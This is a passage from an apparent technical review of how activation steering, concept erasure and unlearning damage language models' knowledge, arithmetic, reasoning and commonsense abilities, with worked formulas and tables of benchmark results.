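Damage can grow much faster than the steering coefficient. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a feature that makes it refuse requests. Clamping the feature at 10 lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.8% to 58.6%, and raising the clamp to 12 lowered it by another 23 points. One likely reason is that a transformer rescales the residual stream before each block processes it, so a large added vector makes everything else in the stream relatively smaller.

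The best layer to steer differs between models. Herbster and colleagues steered at every layer of two models and had another language model grade the answers for honesty or compassion and for coherence, meaning fluency, structure and grammar. Steering worked best around layers 26 to 29 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80, and around layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64. When they steered Llama towards compassion with high coefficients, coherence fell severely beyond layer 30. They did not repeat the capability tests at every layer, so the sweep can't show whether steering at some layers harms arithmetic, for example, more than knowledge.

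Token position matters because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Steering every token changes how the model represents the prompt as well as everything it writes. Steering only the last token of the prompt directly changes a single position, which affects later tokens only through attention to it and through the words the model has already written.

Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token with steering only the tokens that the model writes. They first told Llama to be dishonest, which lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100, and then steered it back towards honesty, using the same layer and coefficient for both methods. Steering every token raised the score to 75, with coherence at 89. Steering only the written tokens raised it to 38, with coherence at 91. Because the second method had a much smaller effect on honesty, a fair comparison would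 raise its coefficient until the two effects matched. It would also need capability scores for both methods, which Herbster and colleagues reported only for steering every token.

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt to make models answer from a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They checked for side effects on questions without such a conflict, which the unsteered models answered correctly at least 99% of the time. After steering with a few carefully chosen features, three models still scored between 95% and 99%. An older method that steers many more features lowered the scores to between 77% and 95%.

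Narrow steering largely preserved open-book recall, but this is a lenient test because the steering was meant to encourage the model to read the passage.

Damage can also build up during a conversation, which can't be detected with single-question benchmarks. Herbster and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations with a distressed user while steering Llama towards compassion. With a fixed steering coefficient, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn.

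### A geometric measure of damage

The length of αv is a crude guide to how much steering disturbs a model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that two shifts of the same length can do very different amounts of harm, depending on their direction. Their measure is

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is a matrix that gives the cost of moving in each direction. They call the result collateral damage, but it measures disturbance inside the model and not the loss of an ability.

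The formula measures how much steering affects the other concepts that the model represents. If another concept corresponds to a direction f, steering changes the activation's alignment with f by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all the other concepts gives the formula above, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ.

Nobody can list all of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues use ordinary activations instead. They run the model on general web text, collect 100,000 activation vectors at each intervention point, scale each vector h to length 1, and average hhᵀ to get the second moment of the activations. The penalty on a shift is then high if ordinary activations tend to be large along the same direction.

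A small example shows the effect. Imagine a model with only two dimensions whose ordinary activations are (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28), (−0.96, 0.28) and (−0.96, −0.28), all equally common. The average square is 0.92 along the first axis and 0.08 along the second, and the average product of the two coordinates is zero, so

Σ = [0.92, 0; 0, 0.08]

A shift of 0.1 along the first axis carries a penalty of 0.1² × 0.92 = 0.0092. The same shift along the second axis carries a penalty of 0.1² × 0.08 = 0.0008, so the first penalty is 11.5 times as large.

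This measure gives little weight to changes along directions that web text rarely uses, even if an ability depends on them. Long mathematical reasoning might be such an ability. Nguyen and colleagues note that one could compute Σ from other texts to protect particular tasks.

It also conflicts with Ren and colleagues' theory of model editing, which holds that a change does more harm along directions where activations normally vary little. Under that theory, the shift along the second axis in the example would do more harm. Each group found that its measure tracked damage in some experiments, one with steering and the other with weight edits, but nobody has compared the two measures in the same experiment.

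### Does the measure predict lost accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues tested their measure on Qwen2.5-14B, using two steering methods at a range of strengths. They used 100-question versions of six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions. On every benchmark, accuracy fell almost linearly as the measure rose, with a correlation below −0.9.

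The correlations are weaker support than they look, because stronger steering both raises the measure and lowers accuracy. Almost any quantity that grows with steering strength would correlate well with the loss of accuracy, and the plain length of the shift might do as well as the quadratic formula. The correlations also don't show how steep each line is, so we can't use them to judge whether arithmetic falls faster than commonsense.

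A better test is whether steering that keeps the quadratic measure low also preserves abilities. Nguyen and colleagues built such a method, called COAST. It rotates an activation, keeping its length fixed, until it has a chosen alignment with the steering direction. Because activations have thousands of dimensions, many endpoints satisfy this condition, like the points on one line of latitude with the steering direction as the north pole. An older method, Slerp, takes the shortest route to that latitude. COAST starts from Slerp's endpoint and moves along the latitude towards a point where the measure is lower. If the measure weighted every direction equally, the two methods would choose the same endpoint.

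COAST did much less harm than plain addition (h′ = h + αv). When plain addition produced the intended behaviour 30–40% of the time in Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the model's performance by 10–20%. At the same rate of success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition, and COAST slowed the models by no more than 4%.

Slerp did nearly as well without Σ, so most of this advantage probably comes from something else. Averaged over the six tests and a range of strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points on each of four models. Both methods preserve the activation's length, and in these experiments both set a gentler target for tokens only weakly related to the steering direction.

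The next table gives COAST's score minus Slerp's, in percentage points, for each test.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.15 | +2.28 | +0.29 | +1.82 |
| MMLU | −0.12 | +0.50 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| ARC | −0.55 | +0.08 | −0.41 | +0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.48 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| HellaSwag | −0.40 | −1.15 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| WinoGrande | −1.11 | +0.35 | +0.16 | −0.12 |

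COAST's clearest gains were on GSM8K, the only one of the six tests where it did better on all four models. This is weak evidence that arithmetic word problems are especially sensitive to careless steering, because the gains are small for a test of 100 questions, on which a single score has a standard error of several points. Comparing the methods on the same questions reduces this noise, but if each comparison were a coin toss, COAST would still do better on all four models in at least one of the six tests about a third of the time.

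### Knowledge against arithmetic

O'Brien and colleagues published the first of these studies in 2024. They looked for features that make a model refuse unsafe requests, and found that turning them up also lowered scores on ordinary questions. They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The next table shows how much of its original score each model kept on MMLU and GSM8K, with MMLU also corrected for chance.

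| Model and steering | MMLU, raw | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, two refusal features at 4 | 96% | 93% | 102% |
| Phi-3 Mini, two refusal features at 6 | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| Phi-3 Mini, one refusal feature at 10 | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| Phi-3 Mini, one refusal feature at 12 | 52% | 25% | 43% |
| Phi-3 Mini, two refusal features at 12 | 38% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal steering at 2.5 | 87% | 79% | 77% |

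In the raw figures, the order depends on the strength. Weak steering hurts only MMLU, while strong steering hurts GSM8K more. The correction removes this reversal. On Phi-3 Mini, MMLU then loses more than GSM8K in every row. On Llama, the two losses are too close to separate. (The Llama GSM8K score, 60.65%, also appears in O'Brien and colleagues' table as a refusal rate, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

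The correction assumes that a damaged model guesses, and there is some evidence that the steered Phi-3 Mini did. It chose option C on MMLU much more often than any other letter. A model that always answered C would score about 25%, the same as random guessing, even if it had lost no knowledge. Some of the lost MMLU margin may therefore reflect a bias towards C rather than missing knowledge. A closed-book test with written answers, such as TriviaQA, would help to separate the two, but O'Brien and colleagues did not run one.

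TruthfulQA seems to have the opposite problem, since its score hardly changes once the damage is severe. It fell from 65.0% to 53.8% with one feature clamped at 12. Clamping the second feature as well lowered it only to 53.2%, even though MMLU fell to chance and GSM8K to 8%. A model that has lost nearly all its abilities can apparently still score about 53%.

Refusals don't explain the losses. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question, and scores fell in all five broad categories of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics. The SAE itself doesn't explain the losses either, since passing activations through it without clamping anything had little effect on the scores.

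To check whether refusal was a special case, the researchers also steered an apparently unrelated feature that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. This could lower the scores even more than steering the refusal feature did, so the damage doesn't come from a particular conflict between safety and ability. The steered model also made up facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

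### Steering towards honesty and compassion

Herbster and colleagues tested larger and newer models on MMLU and two other benchmarks: MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades 80 conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge picks the better of the steered and unsteered models' answers. They concluded that MMLU was the most sensitive of the three.

The researchers compared three ways of steering. The first adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two measure how far each activation lies along the steering direction and leave it alone if it is already on the honest or compassionate side of a boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the remaining activations to one fixed target, while Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves each in proportion to its distance from the boundary. Llama-3.3-70B had the following MMLU scores at the settings the researchers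 judged best for each method:

| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Same vector on every token | about 69% | about 75% |
| StTP | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| StMP | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The largest drop, 16 points, came from steering towards honesty with StTP. The model kept 71% of its margin over chance. Herbster and colleagues attribute the drop to StTP steering ordinary text. On Llama, many tokens in neutral questions are slightly on the dishonest side of the boundary, even though nothing about them is dishonest. StTP moves them all the way to the target, which here was 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers.

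StMP moves such tokens only slightly. If the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and a neutral token is at −0.1, StTP moves the token by 10.1. StMP moves it by 2α × 0.1, which is 0.8 at the coefficient of 4 that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty. But StMP was also less effective. It raised Llama's honesty score to 62, compared with 77 for StTP, so some of the difference in damage may reflect weaker steering.

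The same honesty steering with StTP did not reduce Qwen3.6-27B's abilities. The 16-point fall is therefore specific to one combination of model, direction and method, and doesn't show that knowledge generally degrades first. The three tests also don't include a dedicated test of arithmetic or commonsense, and there is no common scale for comparing an MMLU percentage with a grade out of 10.

Fluency was a poor indicator of capability loss. Herbster and colleagues accepted only steering settings that preserved at least 90% of the model's normal coherence, but the setting that lowered its MMLU score by 16 points met that threshold.

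### Long reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, provide the only scores here on tests of long reasoning. They steered Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with the three SAE features that best distinguished written-out mathematical reasoning from ordinary text. They steered strongly, adding each feature's direction at twice the largest value the feature had reached on the reasoning texts. Their percentage scores match whole numbers of questions on one year's AIME and on GPQA Diamond.

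| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% (8 right) | 37.9% (75 right) |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% (6 right) | 13.6% (27 right) |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% (3 right) | 20.2% (40 right) |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% (8 right) | 33.3% (66 right) |

Judging by the raw scores, the order of failure appears to depend on which feature is steered. When feature 1053 was steered, the model kept 75% of its AIME score but only 36% of its GPQA score. When feature 0 was steered, it kept 38% of its AIME score and 53% of its GPQA score. Both features come from the same layer of the same model, and the researchers used the same rule to set the steering strength.

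But guessing on GPQA would produce about 50 correct answers. With feature 0, the model got 40, which is no better than guessing, though it still solved three AIME problems. With feature 1053, it got 27, which is too few to be bad luck, so the model had probably stopped giving a usable answer to many questions. After correcting for chance, GPQA scores fell more than AIME scores with all three features. The AIME results are also very noisy, since the two more harmful features differ by three problems.

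GPQA tests knowledge as well as reasoning, and the unsteered model scored only 13 points above chance on it, so the larger loss on GPQA doesn't show that scientific reasoning is more fragile than mathematical reasoning.

A feature's label does not reliably predict which capability will break when the feature is steered. Ma and colleagues started with features that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning features. Across the models and layers they tested, between 45% and 90% of these features became more active when they inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning. They examined 248 of the remaining features more closely and found none that reliably tracked reasoning. Steering a supposed reasoning feature may therefore mostly push the model towards stock phrases, and scores may fall because those phrases disrupt its answers.

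### Commonsense

Among these studies, only the one by Nguyen and colleagues reports commonsense scores. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell as the quadratic measure rose, as it did on the other four tests. This shows that steering can damage commonsense, but not how much or how early. The study's table of scores for each test compares COAST with Slerp but omits the unsteered models, so it can't be used to calculate retention.

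Neither COAST nor Slerp consistently scored higher on commonsense tests. The largest gaps were on the two Llama models, where COAST scored 1.15 points lower than Slerp on HellaSwag with one model and 1.11 points lower on WinoGrande with the other. With 100 questions per test, either gap could easily be noise. There is clearer evidence of harm from model editing, where commonsense was the first ability to decline when PMET was used on Mistral-7B. A steering study that tested only knowledge and arithmetic would miss such a decline.

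## What else is lost when a concept is erased from the representations?

Concept erasure removes information from a model's activations, whereas steering pushes them in a chosen direction. Erasure tends to do the most harm to whatever is closely related to the erased concept. Erasing information about a text's source, for example, has not measurably harmed performance on general search tasks, but erasing part-of-speech information has left some language models worse at predicting text than a baseline that uses only word frequencies.

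### Erasing a single direction

The simplest kind of erasure assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, an activation x becomes

x′ = x − (v·x)v

The dot product v·x measures how far x extends along v, so subtracting (v·x)v from x leaves nothing along v. This operation, called a projection, moves each activation by a different amount, and repeating it changes nothing.

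Projecting out a concept's direction v also weakens every other concept whose direction is not perpendicular to v. Suppose v and a second concept's direction u are unit vectors, and the cosine between them is 0.3. Erasing v turns u into u − 0.3v, which has a squared length of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, a loss of 9%. With a cosine of 0.8, the loss would be 64%. The model may still perform well with what remains, so a loss of length doesn't translate directly into a loss of ability.

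Concepts can also be correlated in the data even when their directions are perpendicular. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which only two verb forms occur, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. One axis represents whether the verb is singular or plural, and the other represents which verb it is. Erasing the first axis does not remove all information about grammatical number, because "go" is always singular in this example and "walk" is always plural. Removing all of that information also requires erasing the identity of the verb.

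### Repeated projections

One projection is often not enough, because a new classifier may find the same concept along another direction. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore works in rounds. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the directions that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left.

Even many rounds of INLP can leave part of a concept behind. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied 32 rounds to five language models to erase a signal of correctness. Classifiers could still detect the signal, with scores between 0.58 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RLACE, which searches directly for the best projection, lowered the scores for all five models to about 0.5.

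Each round of INLP also removes dimensions that other concepts may use. The *LEACE* paper used 20 rounds to erase parts of speech from BERT, an early Google language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. This removed 360 of them, yet a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. The paper cites Kumar, Tan and Sharma, who showed in theory and experiments that INLP needlessly removes useful information unrelated to the concept. The damage accumulates across layers, so applying INLP to several of them turns a model's output into gibberish.

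### LEACE's one-step answer

LEACE calculates the erasure in one step. Its authors prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. To hide parts of speech, for instance, the average activation for nouns must equal the average for verbs. Many edits would achieve this. LEACE chooses the one that minimizes the mean squared distance between the original activations and the edited ones:

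x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses this. P projects onto the directions correlated with the concept after rescaling. LEACE isolates the part of the activation linearly related to the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

A small example shows why LEACE does less damage than plain projection. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, but only the first is correlated with the concept. Projecting out the first axis sets the first number to zero, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second number, which is the best linear estimate of the first that is uncorrelated with the concept. The mean squared change is 0.36.

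A small change to the activations can still harm an ability that depends on the information that was changed. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) therefore adds a second condition, that the activations keep their covariance with a task the researcher wants to protect. The researcher must name this task in advance.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to erase concepts from the activations of GPT-2 and Llama 2, then estimated how much information about the next word, apart from the erased concept, survived. Essentially all of it survived when they erased whether a verb was singular or plural, and 95% survived when they erased grammatical gender from a French GPT-2. When they erased opinions about a restaurant's food, noise, service or ambience, typically only 60% to 84% survived. Each erasure removed a single direction, so the number of directions can't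 explain the difference. A likely reason is that such opinions are correlated with much else in a review, although the estimates for them also varied considerably between runs.

### Erasing parts of speech

The LEACE paper's best-known experiment, from 2023, erased information about parts of speech at every layer of seven language models. The researchers worked from the earliest layer to the last and recalculated the erasure at each one, as MEMIT does with its edits. They then measured how well the models predicted ordinary text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

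| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Erasing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions did little harm. SAL is an older eraser that does not adjust for correlations between features. It removes the same linear information as LEACE, so its extra loss comes from damage that the erasure did not require. A study that used only SAL would have exaggerated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

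LEACE did severe damage. Three of the four Pythia models ended up with scores worse than 2.66, the score for predicting each token from its frequency alone. Much of this damage may come directly from erasing part-of-speech information, since it is hard to predict the next word without knowing whether it should be a noun or a verb. The experiment can't separate that effect from damage to unrelated abilities.

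The random control is also lenient, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not how much the activations change, and a random direction may contain little of their variation. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used energy-matched random erasure, which should be a stricter control. Energy usually means squared length, so this control presumably removes about as much of each activation as LEACE does.

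Billa used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how much closer together this brought pairs of sentences that differ in the concept. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank these distances by about 10%, compared with 7% for sentiment and 3% for entailment. Random erasure changed them by less than 1% at every layer reported. LEACE's effect was therefore specific to the concept, but this measure can't show what else it damaged.

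Billa also ran 11 specificity checks on a set of five tasks, and three failed. One of the three used a task that Billa considers too easy to reveal a loss; BERT scored 96.3% on it before the erasure. In another, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at deeper layers raised accuracy on average.

### Word translation and document search

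Two studies tested whether LEACE spares tasks that should not need the erased concept. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small models to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese and pruned them to find subnetworks that handled unfamiliar sentence structures well. They also erased constituency (where phrases begin and end) and dependency (the grammatical relations between words) in turn. One subnetwork translated 91.4% of sentences with unfamiliar structures correctly, but almost none after constituency was erased.

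Translating individual content words does not require syntax, and the ability largely survived. Accuracy for the whole model fell from 90.1% to 88.8% without constituency and to 90.0% without dependency. The largest drop, from 88.0% to 81.2%, was in a subnetwork without constituency. These are averages of three runs that differed by several points, so most of the drops could be noise. A linear classifier also produced the word translations from the model's activations, which shows that the information was still there but not that the model could still use it.

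Erasure can even improve an ability. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. When Kumon and Yanaka erased the phrase structure of modified direct objects, one subnetwork became considerably better at sentences where such a phrase modified the subject, apparently because it had relied too heavily on the pattern from training.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector so that a computer can find similar documents. These vectors often reflect a text's source or language as well as its subject. Using LEACE to erase the source and language information improved searches. With one model, searching with a German or Italian court summary returned its counterpart in the other language as the first result 83% of the time, up from 18% before erasure.

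To look for side effects, Fan and colleagues applied two erasers trained to remove a document's source to unrelated benchmarks. Neither eraser lowered average performance on legal or news retrieval, or on eight tests of how well the vectors reflect similarity of meaning. They did not run these tests after erasing language, but erasing language never reduced performance on a separate task, finding translations of a sentence. When they removed the main directions of variation instead of using LEACE, scores on the general benchmarks fell sharply.

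These results are good evidence that LEACE can remove a label with little loss on tasks that don't depend on it. They come from systems that compare documents, so they don't show whether a chatbot would still reason or recall facts after the same edit.

### Staying where natural activations lie

LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from detecting a concept, and removing what nonlinear ones can detect may require larger changes. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) proposes a way to limit the harm. It assumes that the activations produced by ordinary inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full activation space. Its manifold constraint hypothesis holds that, of two edits that erase a concept equally well, the one that keeps activations on this surface does less harm to other concepts. This favours edits along directions in which activations naturally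 vary, whereas the quadratic damage measure for steering penalizes edits along directions in which activations are usually large.

The MANCE method trains a nonlinear classifier to detect the concept and calculates which change to an activation would most affect the classifier's prediction. It then finds the natural activations most similar to the one being edited and identifies the main directions in which these neighbours differ. It applies only the part of the change that lies along those directions, with a step size that depends on how far away the neighbours are. MANCE repeats this many times and retrains the classifier every eight rounds.

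Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, which gives 39 settings. Each concept had a control that the erasure should preserve, such as a person's profession when gender was erased from short biographies. They limited how much accuracy a classifier could lose on the control, then measured how much better than guessing a new classifier could still predict the erased concept. The next table compares their best version, which applies LEACE first, with a version that lacks the manifold constraint. Both scores are averages over the settings that stayed within the limit.

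| Allowed loss on control | Concept still detectable, with constraint | Concept still detectable, without constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 points (33 settings) | 5.7 points (20 settings) |
| 3 points | 0.0 points (37 settings) | 9.8 points (30 settings) |
| 5 points | 0.0 points (38 settings) | 10.0 points (32 settings) |
| 10 points | 0.0 points (39 settings) | 9.8 points (33 settings) |

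The constrained version erased more and stayed within the limit more often. LEACE alone lowered the control score by at most one point in 38 of the 39 settings, but it left the concept detectable by about 18 points.

This supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate it, because the unconstrained version differs from the full method in two ways. Besides lacking the constraint, it takes steps of one fixed size, whereas the full method adjusts each step to the activation's surroundings. The researchers also appear to have used the test data to pick each method's best round, which favors methods with many rounds. All the scores come from classifiers applied to the activations, and nobody put the edited activations back into the language models to test what the models could still do.

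The same paper gives direct evidence that erasing a concept does the most damage to concepts correlated with it. The researchers erased 40 attributes, such as whether a person is male, from vectors that represent photographs of faces. Their best method stayed within the tighter of two limits for 39 of the 40 when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when the controls were the five most correlated, such as lipstick and heavy makeup for "male".

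### Erasing a concept from the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of how erasure affects different abilities. Its method, PISCES, erases what a model knows about a topic such as Harry Potter or guns. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break the vectors stored in the MLP weights into features, and identifies the relevant features by the words they promote or suppress. It then sets those features to negative values, rebuilds the vectors and puts them back into the weights.

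The researchers erased 11 topics from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with PISCES and four other methods. ELM, the only one not described so far, trains a small update to the weights. The researchers separately scored knowledge of similar topics (such as *The Lord of the Rings* when they erased Harry Potter), MMLU, and how coherently the model followed everyday instructions. The figures show raw retention.

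| Model and method | Erased topic | Similar topics | MMLU | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16% | 38% | 57% | 50% |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 25% | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma, ELM | 15% | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemma, RMU | 22% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14% | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama, MEMIT | 25% | 59% | 93% | 89% |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 74% | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| Llama, ELM | 21% | 71% | 98% | 98% |
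| Llama, RMU | 8% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama, PISCES | 8% | 88% | 99% | 99% |

Apart from the erased topic itself, knowledge of similar topics fell most in every row. Damage to related knowledge is also a familiar problem in unlearning. PISCES did the least harm to similar topics on both models, but erasing topics that required it to edit many features tended to lower MMLU scores more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect this is because small errors from rebuilding the vectors add up.

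The test formats exaggerate the contrast, because models wrote free answers about similar topics, where guessing scores close to zero, but chose between four options on MMLU. The paper gives no unedited MMLU scores, but other work on the same models suggests about 55% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Using those figures and correcting for chance, the models would retain only about 21% of their MMLU performance with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Gemma, and 69% with AlphaEdit on Llama. In those three rows, MMLU performance would have fallen more than knowledge of similar topics. The order would stay the same in the other seven.

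A follow-up study, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), reduces this problem by asking the same questions about similar topics in both formats. It erased 18 topics from the instruction-trained versions of the same two models. The next table shows retention for RMU and for CRISP, which trains a model to suppress sparse-autoencoder features linked to the topic. The baseline is the score after a very mild edit that added noise to a few token embeddings (the model's initial vectors for each token), so the true losses may be slightly larger.

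| Model and method | Similar topics, four options, corrected | Similar topics, free answers | MMLU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 76% | 59% | 85% |
| Gemma, CRISP | 73% | 53% | 93% |
| Llama, RMU | 81% | 59% | 94% |
| Llama, CRISP | 79% | 57% | 87% |

Scores on similar topics still fell more than MMLU scores when both tests were multiple choice, so nearby knowledge seems more fragile than general knowledge. But retention on the same questions was another 17 to 22 points lower when the models had to write the answers themselves. They could apparently recognize many answers they no longer produced. Scores for fluency and following instructions barely changed and were between 1.91 and 1.97 out of 2 for every edit reported.

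Suslik and colleagues argue that part of the damage comes from ignoring the token embeddings. Models also store knowledge there, so a method that leaves them unedited must change the MLP blocks more aggressively to hide a topic. Their module, EMBER, removes topic-related features from the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. When they added it to CRISP on Gemma, free-answer accuracy on similar topics rose from 42% to 69%. However, it also rose from 2% to 10% on the erased topics, so the combined method erased less by that measure.

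### Reasoning and commonsense

Most erasure studies test only language tasks or MMLU, so they give little evidence about the order in which recall, commonsense and reasoning fail. The PISCES experiments show that erasing a topic easily damages closely related knowledge, but they include no separate test of arithmetic or commonsense for comparison. Erasing a refusal-related direction from reasoning models has generally lowered their scores on benign reasoning tasks.

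## What is lost besides the target when knowledge is unlearned?

Unlearning, like erasing a topic from a model's weights, usually harms closely related knowledge more than general knowledge. It also does some damage to knowledge of unrelated subjects. In the one experiment here that tested arithmetic alongside recall, most methods sharply cut scores on arithmetic word problems but barely changed scores on general facts. Some losses are not mistakes, though, because the strictest definition of unlearning requires a model to lose any ability it gained from the texts it must forget.

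### How gradient ascent works

A language model learns from a text by lowering its loss. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, changing the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

θ′ = θ + η∇L

where θ stands for the weights, L is the loss on the forget set and η is the step size.

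Plain gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit. A token's loss is 0.7 when its probability is 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. The push on the model's score for the token is proportional to 1 − p, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing weights that other knowledge depends on long after the model has stopped producing the target text.

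Researchers often add a second term to limit this, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty when the model's predictions on the retain set drift from the original ones. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push itself. It minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the current probability of a forget text divided by its original probability, and β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ). The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 1, it has dropped to 0.18 by the time the text is a tenth as likely as before, so the changes fade out as the model forgets.

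### How RMU works

RMU changes a model's activations instead of targeting its output probabilities. It picks a random direction u before training and then minimizes the sum of two averages:

average of ‖h − cu‖² over forget tokens + average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens

Here h is a token's activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and c sets how far along u the target point lies. The first term moves all activations on the forget data towards one meaningless point, which leaves later layers little usable information. The second term keeps activations on the retain data close to their original values.

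Suppose a forget token's activation is (3, 4), a retain token's is (3, 5), and cu is (10, 0). The forget token contributes 7² + 4² = 65 to the loss, so training pushes its activation a long way toward cu. The retain token contributes nothing if its activation doesn't change. But the two activations are so close that changing the weights to move one will tend to move the other. The retain term penalizes this only for texts in the retain set, so the activations of similar texts outside it can shift without penalty.

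### Why nearby knowledge suffers

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyzes this effect in linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts θ·x for an example x. When gradient ascent raises the squared error on a forgotten example x_f, each step adds some multiple of x_f to θ, so the prediction for any other example x shifts by the same multiple of x·x_f. The paper proves that the extra squared error on a retained example x, compared with a model retrained without x_f, is proportional to (x·x_f)², apart from a remainder that shrinks as the data grow. For vectors of equal length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one has nine times as much extra error as an example at 0.3.

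Image classifiers showed the same pattern. When Dolgova and Stich made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9, the digits it represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy compared with a classifier retrained without 9s. They also analysed a method that gives the forgotten examples random labels while training on the retained examples as usual. In theory, this can restore the right predictions on the retained examples but not on other examples near the forgotten ones.

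For language models, the clearest test is DUSK, a benchmark that Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built from the profiles of 120 fictional professors. It has five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 of its own. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on all five and then tried to make it unlearn one. The model should forget that document's 12 professors but still know the 60 shared ones, because they also appear in the other four documents. A second model, trained only on those four, is the standard for ideal unlearning.

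For each method, the next table gives the score on the target facts, which was 84 before unlearning, and the score on the other facts as a share of the retrained model's score. Scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct wording. A "drift penalty" penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the retain set. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. TAU does the same after a round of gradient ascent on the most strongly memorized texts.

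| Method | Target facts, score | Shared facts, retention | Facts only in retain set, retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 24 | 52% | 62% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 38 | 65% | 75% |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 25 | 57% | 68% |
| NPO | 43 | 75% | 82% |
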